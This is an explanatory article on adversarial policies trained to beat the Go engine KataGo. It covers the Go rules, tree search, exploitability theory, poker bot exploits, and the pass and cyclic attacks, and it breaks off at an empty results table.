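# Weaker adversaries that beat superhuman Go engines, and what they imply for auditing

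## Go, Go engines, and what "weaker" and "auditing" mean here

A Go engine is a computer program that plays Go, a two-player board game. KataGo, an open-source engine that the programmer David Wu released in 2019, usually beats the best human players easily, according to Scientific American. In 2022 and 2023, a group of researchers trained programs solely to beat KataGo. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) reported in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that their best program wins nearly all its games against KataGo. Yet one of the researchers, a Go novice whom KataGo would easily beat, played that program and won by 36.5 points with one colour and 65.5 with the other.

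The victim is the engine under attack, which does not change while the attacker learns about it. An adversary is a program or person that tries to beat one particular victim rather than play well in general. An adversarial policy is a way of playing that follows the normal rules (the adversary places stones or passes) but makes that particular victim perform badly.

### The rules that matter

Black and White take turns placing stones on the 361 points of a 19-by-19 grid. A stone stays where it is placed unless it is captured. Stones of the same colour that touch along the grid lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and removes the whole group, whatever its size. A group with only one liberty left is in atari, meaning the opponent could capture it on the next move.

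A group is permanently safe once it encloses two separate empty spaces, which players call eyes. An enemy stone played in one eye has no liberties and captures nothing, because the group still has a liberty in the other eye. A group is alive if it can secure two eyes against any attack, and dead if it cannot escape capture against correct play, even while it is still on the board. Much of the skill in Go is telling early which groups will live. Good players usually leave dead stones where they are instead of using moves to remove them.

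Most of the attacks on KataGo involve a cyclic group, a connected set of stones that forms a large ring around other stones. A ring is captured like any other group, when the opponent has filled all its liberties, which lie both inside and outside the ring. In the cyclic attack, as the researchers' website *Adversarial policies in Go* describes it, the adversary builds a group, the victim surrounds it, and the adversary then surrounds the victim's ring and captures it.

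In some positions, each called a ko, the two players could capture single stones from each other forever. *The game of Go*, a short rule set by Tromp and Taylor that many programmers use, prevents this by forbidding any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. This stricter version of the ko rule is called superko.

A player may pass instead of moving, and two passes in a row end the game. Under Tromp-Taylor scoring, a player gets one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty intersection from which paths through empty intersections lead only to their own stones. White also receives a fixed bonus, komi, for moving second (6.5 points in the experiments of Wang and colleagues). In a handicap game, the weaker player takes Black and places several extra stones before White's first move. Wang and colleagues believe that a human professional with a nine-stone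 handicap would beat any opponent, human or machine, almost every time.

Computer scoring differs from human custom in how it treats dead stones. At the end of a game, two people agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. A program that applies Tromp-Taylor rules counts every stone still on the board. A hopeless white stone in Black's territory then scores a point for White, and the empty points around it belong to nobody because they lead to both colours. Black therefore has to capture the stone before passing. Wang and colleagues softened the rule slightly by clearing enemy stones from areas that a simple algorithm can prove safe. The test is strict, since under KataGo's published rules a group is "pass-alive" only if the opponent could never capture it even when its owner passes every turn. KataGo had trained on this modified version more than on any other single rule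 set, and the researchers configured it to play by the same rules in their matches. One of their two attacks nevertheless works by getting KataGo to pass too soon.

### How KataGo chooses a move

DeepMind's engine AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) begins its account of the attacks with this match. A year after the match, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength without learning from human games. KataGo follows the same design with many refinements, which *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes in detail.

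The engine is built around a neural network that takes in a board position and gives two main outputs. The policy network assigns each legal move a probability of being the right one, and the value network estimates the chance of winning. Strictly, these are two "heads" on one shared network, but they are commonly described as two networks. The engine could play whichever move the policy network rates highest, and researchers do test it that way, which they call playing without search.

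Normally KataGo also looks ahead by Monte Carlo tree search. The search grows a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each step starts from the current board, walks down the tree, adds one new position at the end and evaluates it with the network. At every fork the walk takes the move $m$ with the highest score, which a formula called PUCT supplies:

$$\mathrm{score}_m = Q_m + 1.1\,p_m\,\frac{\sqrt{T}}{1+n_m}$$

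Here $p_m$ is the probability that the policy network assigns to the move, $n_m$ is the number of times the search has tried it, $T$ is the total number of tries across all moves from the same position, and $Q_m$ is the mean value of the positions the search has examined after the move. The left-hand term favours moves that have looked good so far. The right-hand term adds a bonus for moves that the policy network rates as probable but the search has seldom tried.

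As an invented example, suppose the search has passed through a position 100 times. Move A has a policy probability of 0.5, 80 tries and an average value of 0.60, so it scores about 0.67. Move B has a probability of 0.1, only 4 tries and an average of 0.55, but it scores 0.77, so the search tries B next. A move with a policy probability of 0.001 would get a bonus of only 0.011. If that move starts 0.2 behind the leading moves, which is about the size of the penalty KataGo can put on untried moves, the search must pass through the position about 33,000 times before trying it once. Search therefore corrects the network's errors, but slowly where the network is confidently wrong, because the network supplies both the suggestions and the evaluations.

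The more positions KataGo has examined after a candidate move, the more likely it is to play that move when the search stops. The visit count is the total number of positions examined across all candidates, and a visit count of one means no search.

The engine trains by self-play, starting from random moves and using search on each turn. The policy network learns to imitate the outcome of the search, and the value network learns to predict who won. The improved network makes the next search better, which produces better games to learn from, and the cycle repeats. Wu adds random noise to the policy during these games so that the search sometimes tries moves it would otherwise have skipped. The network also learns to predict which player will own each point of the board at the end of the game, because the result alone gives very little information about where a game went wrong.

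Wu's first full run lasted 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors (GPUs) and produced 4.2 million games. Volunteers later took over the training, and Wang and colleagues attacked the strongest confidently rated network as of 2022. They estimate that training it took the equivalent of at least 15,881 days on a single V100 GPU, and about 57 million games. In nearly all of those games, KataGo faced an opponent that played and judged positions the same way it did.

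### How strong it is

Go players and engines have Elo ratings, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often the higher-rated player wins. A player who is $d$ points ahead should win a fraction $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$ of games, or about ten in eleven with a 400-point lead.

Wang and colleagues had no games between the network they attacked and top professionals, so they estimated its rating through a chain of other engines. They started with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's engine, which won all 20 of its games against four professionals in the world's top 30 while using 80,000 visits per move. They assumed that ELF would beat the best living player, rated 3845, at least nine times in ten, which gives ELF a rating of 4245. A later version of ELF is about 150 points stronger, at 4395, and the best network in Wu's original paper roughly equals it. The attacked network, playing without search,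 won 27 of 3,200 games against Wu's original network at 1,600 visits, which puts it about 823 points behind. Raising the original network from 1,600 to 80,000 visits adds another 834 points to the gap. Subtracting both from 4395 puts the attacked network without search near 2738, the level of a weak professional.

Search adds the rest of the engine's strength. With 8 visits its estimated rating is 3063, within the world's top 500. With 512 visits it is 4500, more than 600 points above the best human. Each doubling of visits in that range adds about 240 points, and interpolating gives roughly 4020 at 128 visits, a little above the top human rating. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the network as superhuman beyond 128 visits. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the threshold at 64 for a stronger KataGo network from December 2023. Many of the attacks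 succeeded against victims using 4,096 visits or more, far above both thresholds.

This chain of estimates starts from weak evidence, as the researchers admit, because 20 wins out of 20 are statistically compatible with a true win rate of only 83% against such opponents. If ELF beat the best player at that lower rate, every estimate would fall by about 120 points, but the engine at 512 visits would still be more than 500 points ahead of any human. KGS, an online Go server, provides a rough check. Bots running a slightly older KataGo network without search rank about level there with one of Europe's top 100 players. KGS ratings are less reliable than tournament ratings, since people play casually and some may be cheating with an engine.

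A deeper assumption is transitivity. Elo gives each player a single number, which implies that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A usually beats C. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate depends on this being true at high levels of play, but their own adversary violates it. The rating chain may still be a good guide to how KataGo does against ordinary strong opponents, who don't try to exploit it, but it cannot put an upper limit on how badly KataGo might do against an opponent chosen to exploit it.

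For this reason, people disagree about the word "superhuman". *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a post that explains the attacks to general readers, disputes the word because strong human players can beat the strongest engines. Most research papers keep the word and distinguish average-case performance (how well a system does against ordinary opponents) from worst-case performance (how well it does against the opponent most able to beat it). KataGo is superhuman in the average case, and the dispute is mostly about whether that is enough to call it superhuman.

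### Three senses of "weaker"

When a "weaker" player is said to have beaten KataGo, "weaker" can mean that the player has less playing strength, less computation or less knowledge of Go. A player can be weaker in one of these ways but not in the others.

The adversary is plainly weaker than KataGo in playing strength. Wang and colleagues put their best one on KGS for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games against the public and settled at around 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. Kyu ranks count down as players improve, and the expert "dan" grades start above 1 kyu. The test was flawed because the adversary chose its moves as though its human opponents would reply like KataGo. The researchers doubt that a better model of human play would have helped much, because their adversaries did poorly even against versions of KataGo that the adversaries had not trained against.

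It is less clear whether the adversary is weaker in computation. It took about 2,223 V100 GPU-days to train, which is 14% of the minimum estimate for its victim but would still take one GPU six years. The adversary's own network is tiny and needs about a forty-eighth of the arithmetic per position, but the adversary also uses a copy of the victim's network to predict replies. Whether it searches less than its victim depends on the match. At 600 visits per move, it examines about 1,700 times fewer positions than KataGo does at a million visits, but 600 times more than KataGo does without search.

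The adversary's network began with random weights and learned mostly how to beat one opponent. The team member who later copied the attack by hand, however, is an expert Go player. This person is much weaker than KataGo but has a good understanding of when a group is in danger, including the kind of group that KataGo misjudges. A win by such a person is evidence about what a weaker but knowledgeable player can do, but it is little evidence about what someone ignorant of Go can do.

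The adversary was strong in one respect: it had far more access and practice than a professional playing a single game against KataGo. Its access was gray-box, so it could run the victim's network on any position but couldn't see the weights. It also had about a million training games, most of them against an opponent that never adapted.

### What auditing means

Auditing a system means searching for its failures before anyone relies on it. In weak-to-strong auditing, the auditor is a person or program less capable than the system being audited. The audit produces a concrete example of failure, such as the record of a lost game, that the system's developers and users can act on.

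In weak-to-strong generalisation, researchers train a strong model on labels from a weaker model and hope that the strong model will end up better than the weaker one. The weaker model's errors enter the training data, so its labels have to be right fairly often. An auditor, by contrast, can fail on almost every attempt and lose only effort, provided that someone can recognise the attempt that succeeds. In Go, the final score determines who won, and a novice can count it as well as a professional.

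Auditing also differs from ordinary use, even heavy use. By 2022, professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo for three years to train and to analyse their games. As far as Wang and colleagues could tell, nobody had exploited either of the weaknesses that their programs found. They suggest that machine-learned attacks may be an important tool for finding such faults in AI systems.

The Go result can be read as evidence that weaker parties can audit stronger systems, since players far below KataGo's level exposed failures that experts had missed in years of use. It can also be read as evidence that superhuman skill can rest on concepts too unreliable to trust, since KataGo lost large groups through mistakes that a human amateur would have avoided.

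## Why a weak player can beat a strong one

Game theory measures worst-case performance with a quantity called exploitability. Go is a two-player zero-sum game, which means that one player's gain is the other's loss. Score a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and let $v(\pi,\sigma)$ be the average score of a player who follows policy $\pi$ against an opponent who follows policy $\sigma$. (A policy is a complete rule for choosing moves.) The minimax value of the game is the highest average score that a player can guarantee against every possible opponent:

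$$v^*=\max_{\pi}\min_{\sigma}v(\pi,\sigma)$$

If the players take Black and White equally often, the game favours neither of them and $v^*$ is 0.5. The best response to $\pi$ is the opponent policy that holds $\pi$ to its lowest average score. The exploitability of $\pi$ is how far that score falls below the minimax value:

$$\varepsilon(\pi)=v^*-\min_{\sigma}v(\pi,\sigma)$$

Exploitability is 0 for perfect play and 0.5 for a policy that some opponent beats every time. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, average the shortfall over the two seats at the board, as this formula does, while Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians*, add the two shortfalls.

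Any successful adversary gives a lower bound on exploitability, because the best response does at least as well as any opponent found so far. Wang and colleagues' best adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. KataGo therefore scored 0.027, and if the colours were evenly split, its exploitability is at least about 0.473 out of a possible 0.5.

Nobody can compute the exact figure for Go, because finding the best response means searching every possible game. According to Timbers and colleagues, the calculation is barely feasible for a form of poker with about $10^{14}$ decision points, and Go has about $10^{170}$. An attacker can still look for a good response by trial and error. Once the victim's policy is fixed, the victim is part of the environment, so ordinary reinforcement learning (training by reward) applies. The attacker only has to learn what beats this one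 policy, which may be much easier than learning to play Go.

### Rock, paper, scissors and ratings

In rock-paper-scissors, a bad player can beat another player every time. If a win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, a player's exploitability is how far their average score falls below 0.5 against the opponent who does best against them. A player who always chooses rock loses every game to one who always chooses paper, so always-rock has an exploitability of 0.5. Always-paper has the same exploitability because it loses every game to always-scissors. A player who chooses rock 40% of the time and the other two 30% each averages 0.45 against always-paper, so their exploitability is 0.05. Choosing all three at random with equal probability reduces exploitability to 0, but that player also averages only 0.5 against always-rock, so a player who is hard to exploit isn't necessarily good at exploiting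 others.

If always-rock, always-paper and always-scissors play a tournament, each wins half its games and all three get the same Elo rating. The ratings predict a 50% score in every match, although the same player wins every game within a match.

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, proved that any game of this general kind splits into a part that ratings capture and a part that they miss. Let $\phi(a,b)$ be the probability that $a$ beats $b$, minus one half. Then

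$$\phi(a,b)=f(a)-f(b)+c(a,b)$$

where $f$ is a rating and $c$ is a cyclic part that averages to zero over each player's opponents. Take a pool of three: KataGo, the adversary and a human amateur. Suppose that KataGo always beats the amateur, the amateur always beats the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo 97.3% of the time. The ratings come out at 0.009 for KataGo, 0 for the amateur and −0.009 for the adversary. From ratings alone, KataGo should score 51.8% against the adversary, but it scores 2.7%. Nearly everything about this pool is in the cyclic part. Adding a few thousand ordinary players would restore KataGo's high rating, and the one disastrous match would hardly affect it.

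### Steering a strong player into its weak spot

Unlike always-rock, which makes its mistake in every game, a strong Go engine may make its mistake very rarely. Suppose a victim loses whenever the game reaches one particular class of positions and wins every other game. Ordinary opponents, who aren't looking for these positions, reach them in 1 game in 1,000, so the victim wins 99.9% of its games against them. An opponent who steers towards these positions reaches them in 97 games out of 100, so the victim wins 3%. On the Elo scale, the victim looks about 1,200 points stronger than the ordinary opponents and 600 points weaker than the steering one, though its policy is the same throughout.

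Ordinary testing would probably not reveal the problem. A developer who ran 1,000 games against ordinary opponents would have a 37% chance of seeing no losses, and would otherwise see one or two losses that looked like accidents. Fixing the problem would raise the victim's average win rate by a tenth of a percentage point.

The steering opponent needs only enough skill to reach positions the engine misjudges and to finish the game from there. It can play badly otherwise, because the result depends only on who is ahead at the end, and capturing one very large group can outweigh many earlier losses. The engine also makes these positions easier to reach, because it wrongly rates them as good for itself and so does not avoid them.

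### What self-play guarantees

One might expect self-play to remove such faults, since each version of the engine trains by trying to beat an opponent of its own strength. In an idealised form of self-play called fictitious play, two players repeat a game many times, and in each round both choose the best response to the mix of actions the other has used so far. If the opponent has played rock five times, paper three times and scissors twice, the player chooses paper, because it would have won five of those rounds and lost two, a better record than rock or scissors would have had. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in two-player zero-sum games the long-run frequencies of the players' actions converge to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Both policies then have zero exploitability.

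Fictitious play can converge very slowly. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the players' combined exploitability shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ rounds, so that four times as many rounds would halve it. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025) disproved this with a ten-action game in which the rate is only $t^{-1/3}$. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) proved in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* that the exponent can be arbitrarily close to zero. One of their games has 76 actions per player and a rate of $t^{-1/8}$, so halving the exploitability takes about 256 times as many rounds.

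They built these games to be difficult, and Go may be easier. But an "action" in this theory is a complete policy for a whole game, and Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, count more than $10^{567}$ distinct policies for noughts and crosses alone. A long-run guarantee therefore gives little assurance about an engine trained on 57 million games of Go.

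Real training also departs from the idealised procedure. It finds only a somewhat better policy, never an exact best response. The engine plays against recent versions of itself instead of the average of its whole history, and its users run the latest network, although Robinson's proof is about the average. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that self-play assumes a version that beats its predecessor also beats all the earlier ones. This assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors, where training moves from always-rock to always-paper to always-scissors and back to always-rock, and every version is as exploitable as the last.

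Neural networks violate another assumption because they evaluate unfamiliar positions by generalising from familiar ones. They can also forget what they learned earlier in training. Timbers and colleagues suspected this had happened to their own copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's general game-playing program, which wrongly evaluated a kind of board that it had probably seen only at the start of training.

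The two sides in self-play also share blind spots. If 1 in 1,000 of KataGo's training games had reached the positions in the example above, it would have seen them 57,000 times. It would learn little from them if its opponent misjudged them in the same way and never attacked, because KataGo would go on to win games it should have lost. Tseng and colleagues similarly suggest that playing only an opponent of identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration and leave an engine stuck with a flawed way of assessing groups.

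How much this matters seems to vary by game. In small-scale tests of *GARIP* (2026), a modified form of self-play, researchers froze programs trained by plain self-play and trained a new opponent against each. In Connect Four, the new opponent's win rate stayed at 79% however long the frozen program had trained. In another board game, it fell from 52% to 28% as the frozen program's training increased from 250 to 1,000 updates.

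### Do cycles disappear at the top?

Even if self-play struggles with cycles, those cycles might matter only among weak players. Czarnecki and colleagues argue that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height is skill and width is the amount of non-transitivity at that level. The top is widest in the middle, where many styles of play beat one another in cycles, and it narrows towards perfect play, where skill decides nearly everything.

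Part of the argument is a proof that Go contains cycles of at least $2^{1000}$ policies. Players can use their early moves as a code, placing stones on their own half of the board in an order that identifies which policy they are following. This gives each player about 1,000 bits. Each policy can then look up whether it is supposed to win or lose against the other and play accordingly, which makes the cycle possible. These policies are all weak because they waste half the board on signalling, so the cycle is consistent with the claim that the middle of the top is wide.

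The evidence that Go narrows towards the top is weaker. For each game they studied, Czarnecki and colleagues sampled about 1,000 players, mostly by running standard search programs with different settings and random seeds. They found the predicted shape, but they tested Go only on a 3-by-3 board. *JiangJun* (2023) found a similar shape in more than 10,000 human games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess. Neither sample included players trained to beat one particular opponent. Balduzzi and colleagues had already warned that a player who looks inferior in a finite sample may belong to a cycle that the sample only partly covers.

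The adversary is such a player, and it is a serious problem for the simplest version of the spinning-top model, in which everyone in a higher layer beats everyone in a lower one. KataGo, the amateur and the adversary form a cycle, so they must share a layer. A layer that stretches from a beginner's level to far beyond the best human is useless as a measure of skill. Czarnecki and colleagues also have a looser version, in which a higher group only has to do at least as well as a lower one when each group uses its best mixture of players. This looser version allows individual upsets, so the Go result doesn't contradict it.

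A defender of the spinning top can also reply that KataGo is still far from perfect play, where the cycles must vanish by definition. That may be right, but KataGo's wide lead over humans did not make it safe from much weaker players, so the argument does not show that such a lead is enough in practice.

### The same pattern in poker

Researchers had already found severe weaknesses in strong programs for heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker in which players may bet any amount they have left. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) tested leading programs from an annual computer competition with a simple search called local best response.

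The search has access to the victim's policy, so after each action it can work out the exact probability that the victim holds each of the 1,326 possible hands. It then looks one action ahead and assumes that nobody will bet again. If the victim would fold with probability $q$, and the search would otherwise win the hand with probability $w$, then betting $b$ into a pot of $P$ with nothing left to call is worth

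$$qP+(1-q)\left[w(P+b)-(1-w)b\right]$$

If the pot is 10, a bet of 10 has a 40% chance of making the opponent fold and an even chance of winning otherwise. Betting is worth 7 on average and checking is worth 5, so the search bets.

Lisý and Bowling measured the results in thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is a compulsory opening bet. Professionals aim to win about 50 thousandths per hand. The table gives the most the search won from each program and what it won when it could only fold or call.

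| Program | Most won by the search | Won by folding and calling only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 5,062 | 1,048 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 4,789 | 721 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 4,020 | 522 |
| Act1 2016 | 3,302 | 407 |

A player who folds every hand loses only 750 units. Fewer than 24 units separated the top three programs in their 2016 matches, so the tournament results did not reveal losses this large. Slumbot finished ahead of Act1 but lost more to the search. Most of the losses came from a design shortcut in which the programs grouped similar hands and played every hand in a group the same way.

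These figures are lower bounds, so a failed attack is only weak evidence that a program is hard to exploit. The search lost 536 per hand to a program that didn't group its cards, although an exact best response using the same few bet sizes would have won 90. When Lisý and Bowling allowed many more bet sizes, the search won 2,403. The search also lost more than 350 per hand to the program in *DeepStack* (2017), whose developers concluded that either their program was much less exploitable or the search was too simple to find its faults. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) describes a later method that won significantly more from Slumbot than local best response did.

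### What theory leaves open

On theoretical grounds, an engine like KataGo must have weak spots. Wang and colleagues note that perfect play is out of reach in a game as complex as Go, so some opponent must be able to do better than the minimax value against it. Even very high exploitability is not surprising in itself. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess player who loses to one particularly clever line of play with a player who always resigns. Both have the maximum exploitability, because the best response beats both every time.

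They suggest measuring how hard it is to learn to beat a player, for example by the amount of training required. This amount can't be calculated from theory. Self-play tends to find and remove the faults that are easy to discover, so KataGo's remaining faults could have been so obscure that finding them took more computation than training KataGo itself. The only way to learn how much computation was needed was to try to find them.

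## Programs trained to beat KataGo

The method that beat KataGo was first used against simulated robots. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked programs that other researchers had trained by self-play to control two-legged figures in physical contests. In one contest, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Gleave and colleagues kept the runner's network fixed and trained a new blocker by reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for winning. The new blocker had no access to the runner's network and could learn only from what the runner did. Its training took 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the runner's training, and about eight hours on four processor cores.

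The blocker trained by self-play stopped the runner in 47% of contests. The adversary stopped it in 86% without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over with nothing touching it. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues fed the runner a constant value in place of the adversary's position. The runner then won 99% of its contests against the adversary, though it did worse than before against the self-play blocker. The adversary had therefore been winning through what the runner observed, not by getting in its way. Odd behaviour alone was not enough, since blockers that stayed limp or moved at random won less than 1% of the time.

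Training the runner further against this adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the retrained runner. It won at least as often as the old one had, this time by lying where the runner would trip over it.

Timbers and colleagues applied the same idea to Go by training an attacker against a copy of AlphaZero. The attacker looked ahead by tree search and used AlphaZero's policy network to predict AlphaZero's replies. It won about 20% of games when it trained from the start against AlphaZero at 800 simulations per move. It did far better when training began at one simulation per move and rose through 10, 50, 100, 200 and 400 to 800. Wang and colleagues estimate from the published training curves that this attacker won 90% of games against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 simulations. AlphaZero's strength is uncertain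 because this copy belongs to DeepMind and has no record against humans or KataGo. Wang and colleagues' estimates range from about 300th in the world to slightly better than Lee Sedol, depending on which older program they use for comparison.

Timbers and colleagues also compared two versions of AlphaZero that differed in how the value network learned. One version won about 77% of the games between them, but it lost to an adversary trained against it about 40% of the time, compared with 20% for the other version. A developer who chose between them by playing them against each other would have picked the more exploitable engine.

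### How the adversary learns

Wang and colleagues froze KataGo in the same way and adapted its training program to train an adversary, a procedure they call victim-play. The adversary repeatedly plays against the frozen KataGo, and its network learns from the game records much as KataGo's does. The training data includes only positions where it was the adversary's turn, because the aim is to exploit KataGo, not to imitate it.

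The adversary starts with random weights. Copying KataGo's weights would have broken the researchers' own rule of gray-box access. They also expected a random start to encourage exploration, whereas a copy might have become a stronger ordinary player. But a random network loses nearly every game to a strong engine, so at first it can learn almost nothing from wins and losses. KataGo's training program already solved part of this problem because it also trains the network to predict who ends up owning each point, which the network can learn as well from a lost game as from a won one.

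The other part was a curriculum, a series of increasingly strong victims. KataGo's developers have published networks from every stage of its training, so Wang and colleagues could begin with a weak one and move to a stronger victim whenever the adversary's win rate passed a threshold. For the cyclic attack the series had 28 stages. It began with an early KataGo network as small as the adversary's own and went through ten larger or later ones, all without search. After that the network stayed the same and its search grew in steps from 2 visits per move to 131,072. The threshold was 50% for the early stages and 75% once the victim began to search.

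### Looking ahead with the victim's own network

An ordinary search uses the searching player's network to choose moves for both sides, so on the opponent's turns it follows the replies that network rates best for the opponent. This makes sense in self-play, where the opponent uses the same network. An attacker that searched this way would make no use of its information about how the victim plays.

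Wang and colleagues designed a search called Adversarial MCTS (Monte Carlo tree search) that treats the two sides differently. On the adversary's turns, the search scores each move with KataGo's own formula, which takes the move's average value and adds a bonus if the policy network rates the move as probable but the search has seldom tried it. The probabilities come from the adversary's policy network, and the averages and visit counts cover only positions where the adversary is to move or the game is over. This matches the network's training data, which comes only from the adversary's own turns.

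Where the victim is to move, the search doesn't compare scores at all. It runs the victim's policy network on the position $s$ and draws a reply $r$ at random, with the probability that the network assigns to it:

$$\Pr(r\mid s)=\pi_{\text{victim}}(r\mid s)$$

An invented example shows the effect. Suppose the adversary can choose between two moves. A quiet move gives it a 20% chance of winning whatever KataGo does. The other move sets a trap that threatens a large KataGo group. If KataGo saves the group, the adversary's chance falls to 5%. If KataGo plays elsewhere, the adversary captures the group and its chance rises to 95%.

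An ordinary search rejects the trap. Say that the adversary's policy network rates the two replies as equally likely. About 95 of the first 100 tries then go to the saving move, because it is the better reply for KataGo. The trap's average value comes out at about 0.09 and sinks towards 0.05 as the search continues, well below the quiet move's 0.20. Adversarial MCTS draws the reply from KataGo's policy network, which in this example gives the saving move a probability of only 2%. The trap is then worth

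$$0.98\times 0.95+0.02\times 0.05=0.932$$

and the adversary plays it. The figure of 95% also has to come from somewhere. It comes from the adversary's value network, which has learned from how such positions turned out in real games against this victim. KataGo's value network might rate the same position as an almost certain win for KataGo.

The calculation assumes that KataGo plays straight from its policy network. With search, KataGo may find the saving move much more often. The trap is the better choice only if KataGo finds that move less than about 83% of the time, but the sampling method would set the trap even above that rate, because it would still estimate the chance at 2%. A recursive variant avoids this error by running a full KataGo search at every position in the tree where KataGo is to move. This multiplies the computation in the adversary's search by the victim's number of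 visits, so an adversary that examines 600 positions per move would need about 2.5 million visits to model a victim that uses 4,096.

A compromise that takes less compute is to simulate a victim that searches a little. In 50 games against KataGo at a million visits, the adversary lost nine, and the team's Go expert, Kellin Pelrine, found that it had held a winning position in five of them. Wang and colleagues tried the recursive variant from the last winning position in each of those five games. Simulating 10 visits of KataGo's search led the adversary to the right move in two positions, 100 visits in three, and 100,000 visits in all five. Giving the adversary more search of its own did not help, and against KataGo at 4,096 visits it did best with between 128 and 600 visits.

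### The pass attack

The first weakness found by training an adversary was in how KataGo ends the game. The adversary secures one corner, lets KataGo take the rest of the board, and scatters weak stones through KataGo's area. KataGo could easily capture most of these stones, but it passes before doing so. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. The adversary gets points for its corner, which has no KataGo stones in it, while KataGo gets none for the empty parts of its area that the adversary's stones touch.

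One program trained to beat KataGo won 1,047 of 1,048 games against it when KataGo played without search. Training the program took 20.4 V100 GPU-days, 0.13% of the minimum estimate for KataGo's own training. In a further sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After KataGo's last move, its value network put its chance of winning above 99.5%, and on average it predicted a win by about 134 points when it was one move from losing by about 86.

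Many Go players objected that this attack only exploits a scoring rule. Two people would have agreed that the stray stones were dead and removed them, giving KataGo an overwhelming win. Wang and colleagues had switched off an optional setting that makes KataGo pass earlier for the benefit of human opponents, so that setting does not explain why it passed. The engine was also playing by rules it had been trained on.

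The objection still has some force. Because the softened rule clears stray stones from provably safe areas, KataGo often had no need to capture them in training. To pass at the right time without looking ahead, the network must distinguish an area that is provably safe from one that is safe in practice but not provably so. A commenter in *Adversarial policies beat professional level go AIs*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, attributes the attack's success to KataGo's failure to always make this distinction instantly. The commenter also points out that the choice between the plain and softened rules affects only decisions about passing. KataGo did lose under the rules it was set to follow, but the mistake is little evidence of how well it judges a fight.

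Crude programs could also exploit the weakness. One, written by Wang and colleagues, places stones at random as near the edge of the board as it can and passes when passing wins. As White, it won 45% of its games against KataGo without search. It won every game against an older KataGo network without search. The crude programs won almost only as White, usually because of the bonus for moving second, whereas the trained adversary won with both colours, often by more than 50 points.

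A small amount of search was enough to defeat the trained adversary in most games. Against KataGo with 8 visits, the adversary won 15% of games with the sampling method and 88% with the recursive one, but at 16 visits even the recursive method won only 8%. This adversary had trained only against victims without search, however, so its low win rate doesn't show that 16 visits would defeat every attack of this kind. An earlier version of the study, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, reported a win rate above 80% against a nearly superhuman KataGo that also lost by ending the game too soon.

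Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo by hand so that it could pass only when it had no legal moves left outside territory that was provably its own. The pass adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version. The patch hardly changed KataGo's ordinary strength, since the patched engine won 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one without search and 461 of 1,000 with 2,048 visits each.

The patch that stopped KataGo from passing created a new weakness. In a standoff that players call seki, whichever side moves first loses stones, so both sides should leave the area alone. An engine that may not pass eventually has to make the losing move. The researchers discovered this when they trained another adversary, starting from an early KataGo network's weights instead of random ones. It learned to set up these standoffs and consistently beat the patched engine, but it lost to the unpatched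 one.

### The cyclic attack

The patch was meant to keep the attacker from relearning the passing trick. *Adversarial policies in Go* explains that the patch worked better than the researchers had expected, because the next adversary found an attack that beats KataGo even when KataGo searches deeply.

In a typical game that Pelrine analysed, the adversary opened with poor moves, and KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passed 90% by move 9. At move 20 the adversary began to build a small group that was dead by normal standards, and KataGo surrounded it. From move 74 the adversary slowly enclosed the surrounding stones, which eventually formed a ring. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move and won by a huge margin. Pelrine thought that even someone who had played for only a few months might have found that move. KataGo played elsewhere, lost the ring, and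 had no chance to recover in the remaining 109 moves.

In most of these games, KataGo's predicted chance of winning stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. The winning margin tends to be large whichever side wins. *Adversarial policies in Go* lists ten sample games against the patched engine at 4,096 visits, of which the adversary won eight by between 47.5 and 133.5 points and lost two by 155.5 and 231.5. The adversary loses heavily when its trap fails because it gives up most of the board to set it.

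About 40% of the way through training, the adversary was beating KataGo when KataGo played without search. It crowded a large KataGo group, often not a ring, with single stones that KataGo could capture, and KataGo failed to detect that the group was running out of liberties. This almost never worked against an engine with 4,096 visits, probably because the danger was only a move or two away, close enough for the search to find. The adversary began targeting rings about halfway through training. It beat deep search consistently only near the end, after it learned to induce KataGo's decisive mistake several moves before the capture.

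The table gives the finished adversary's win rates. It examined 600 positions per move throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | Against the unpatched engine | Against the patched engine |
|---|---:|---:|
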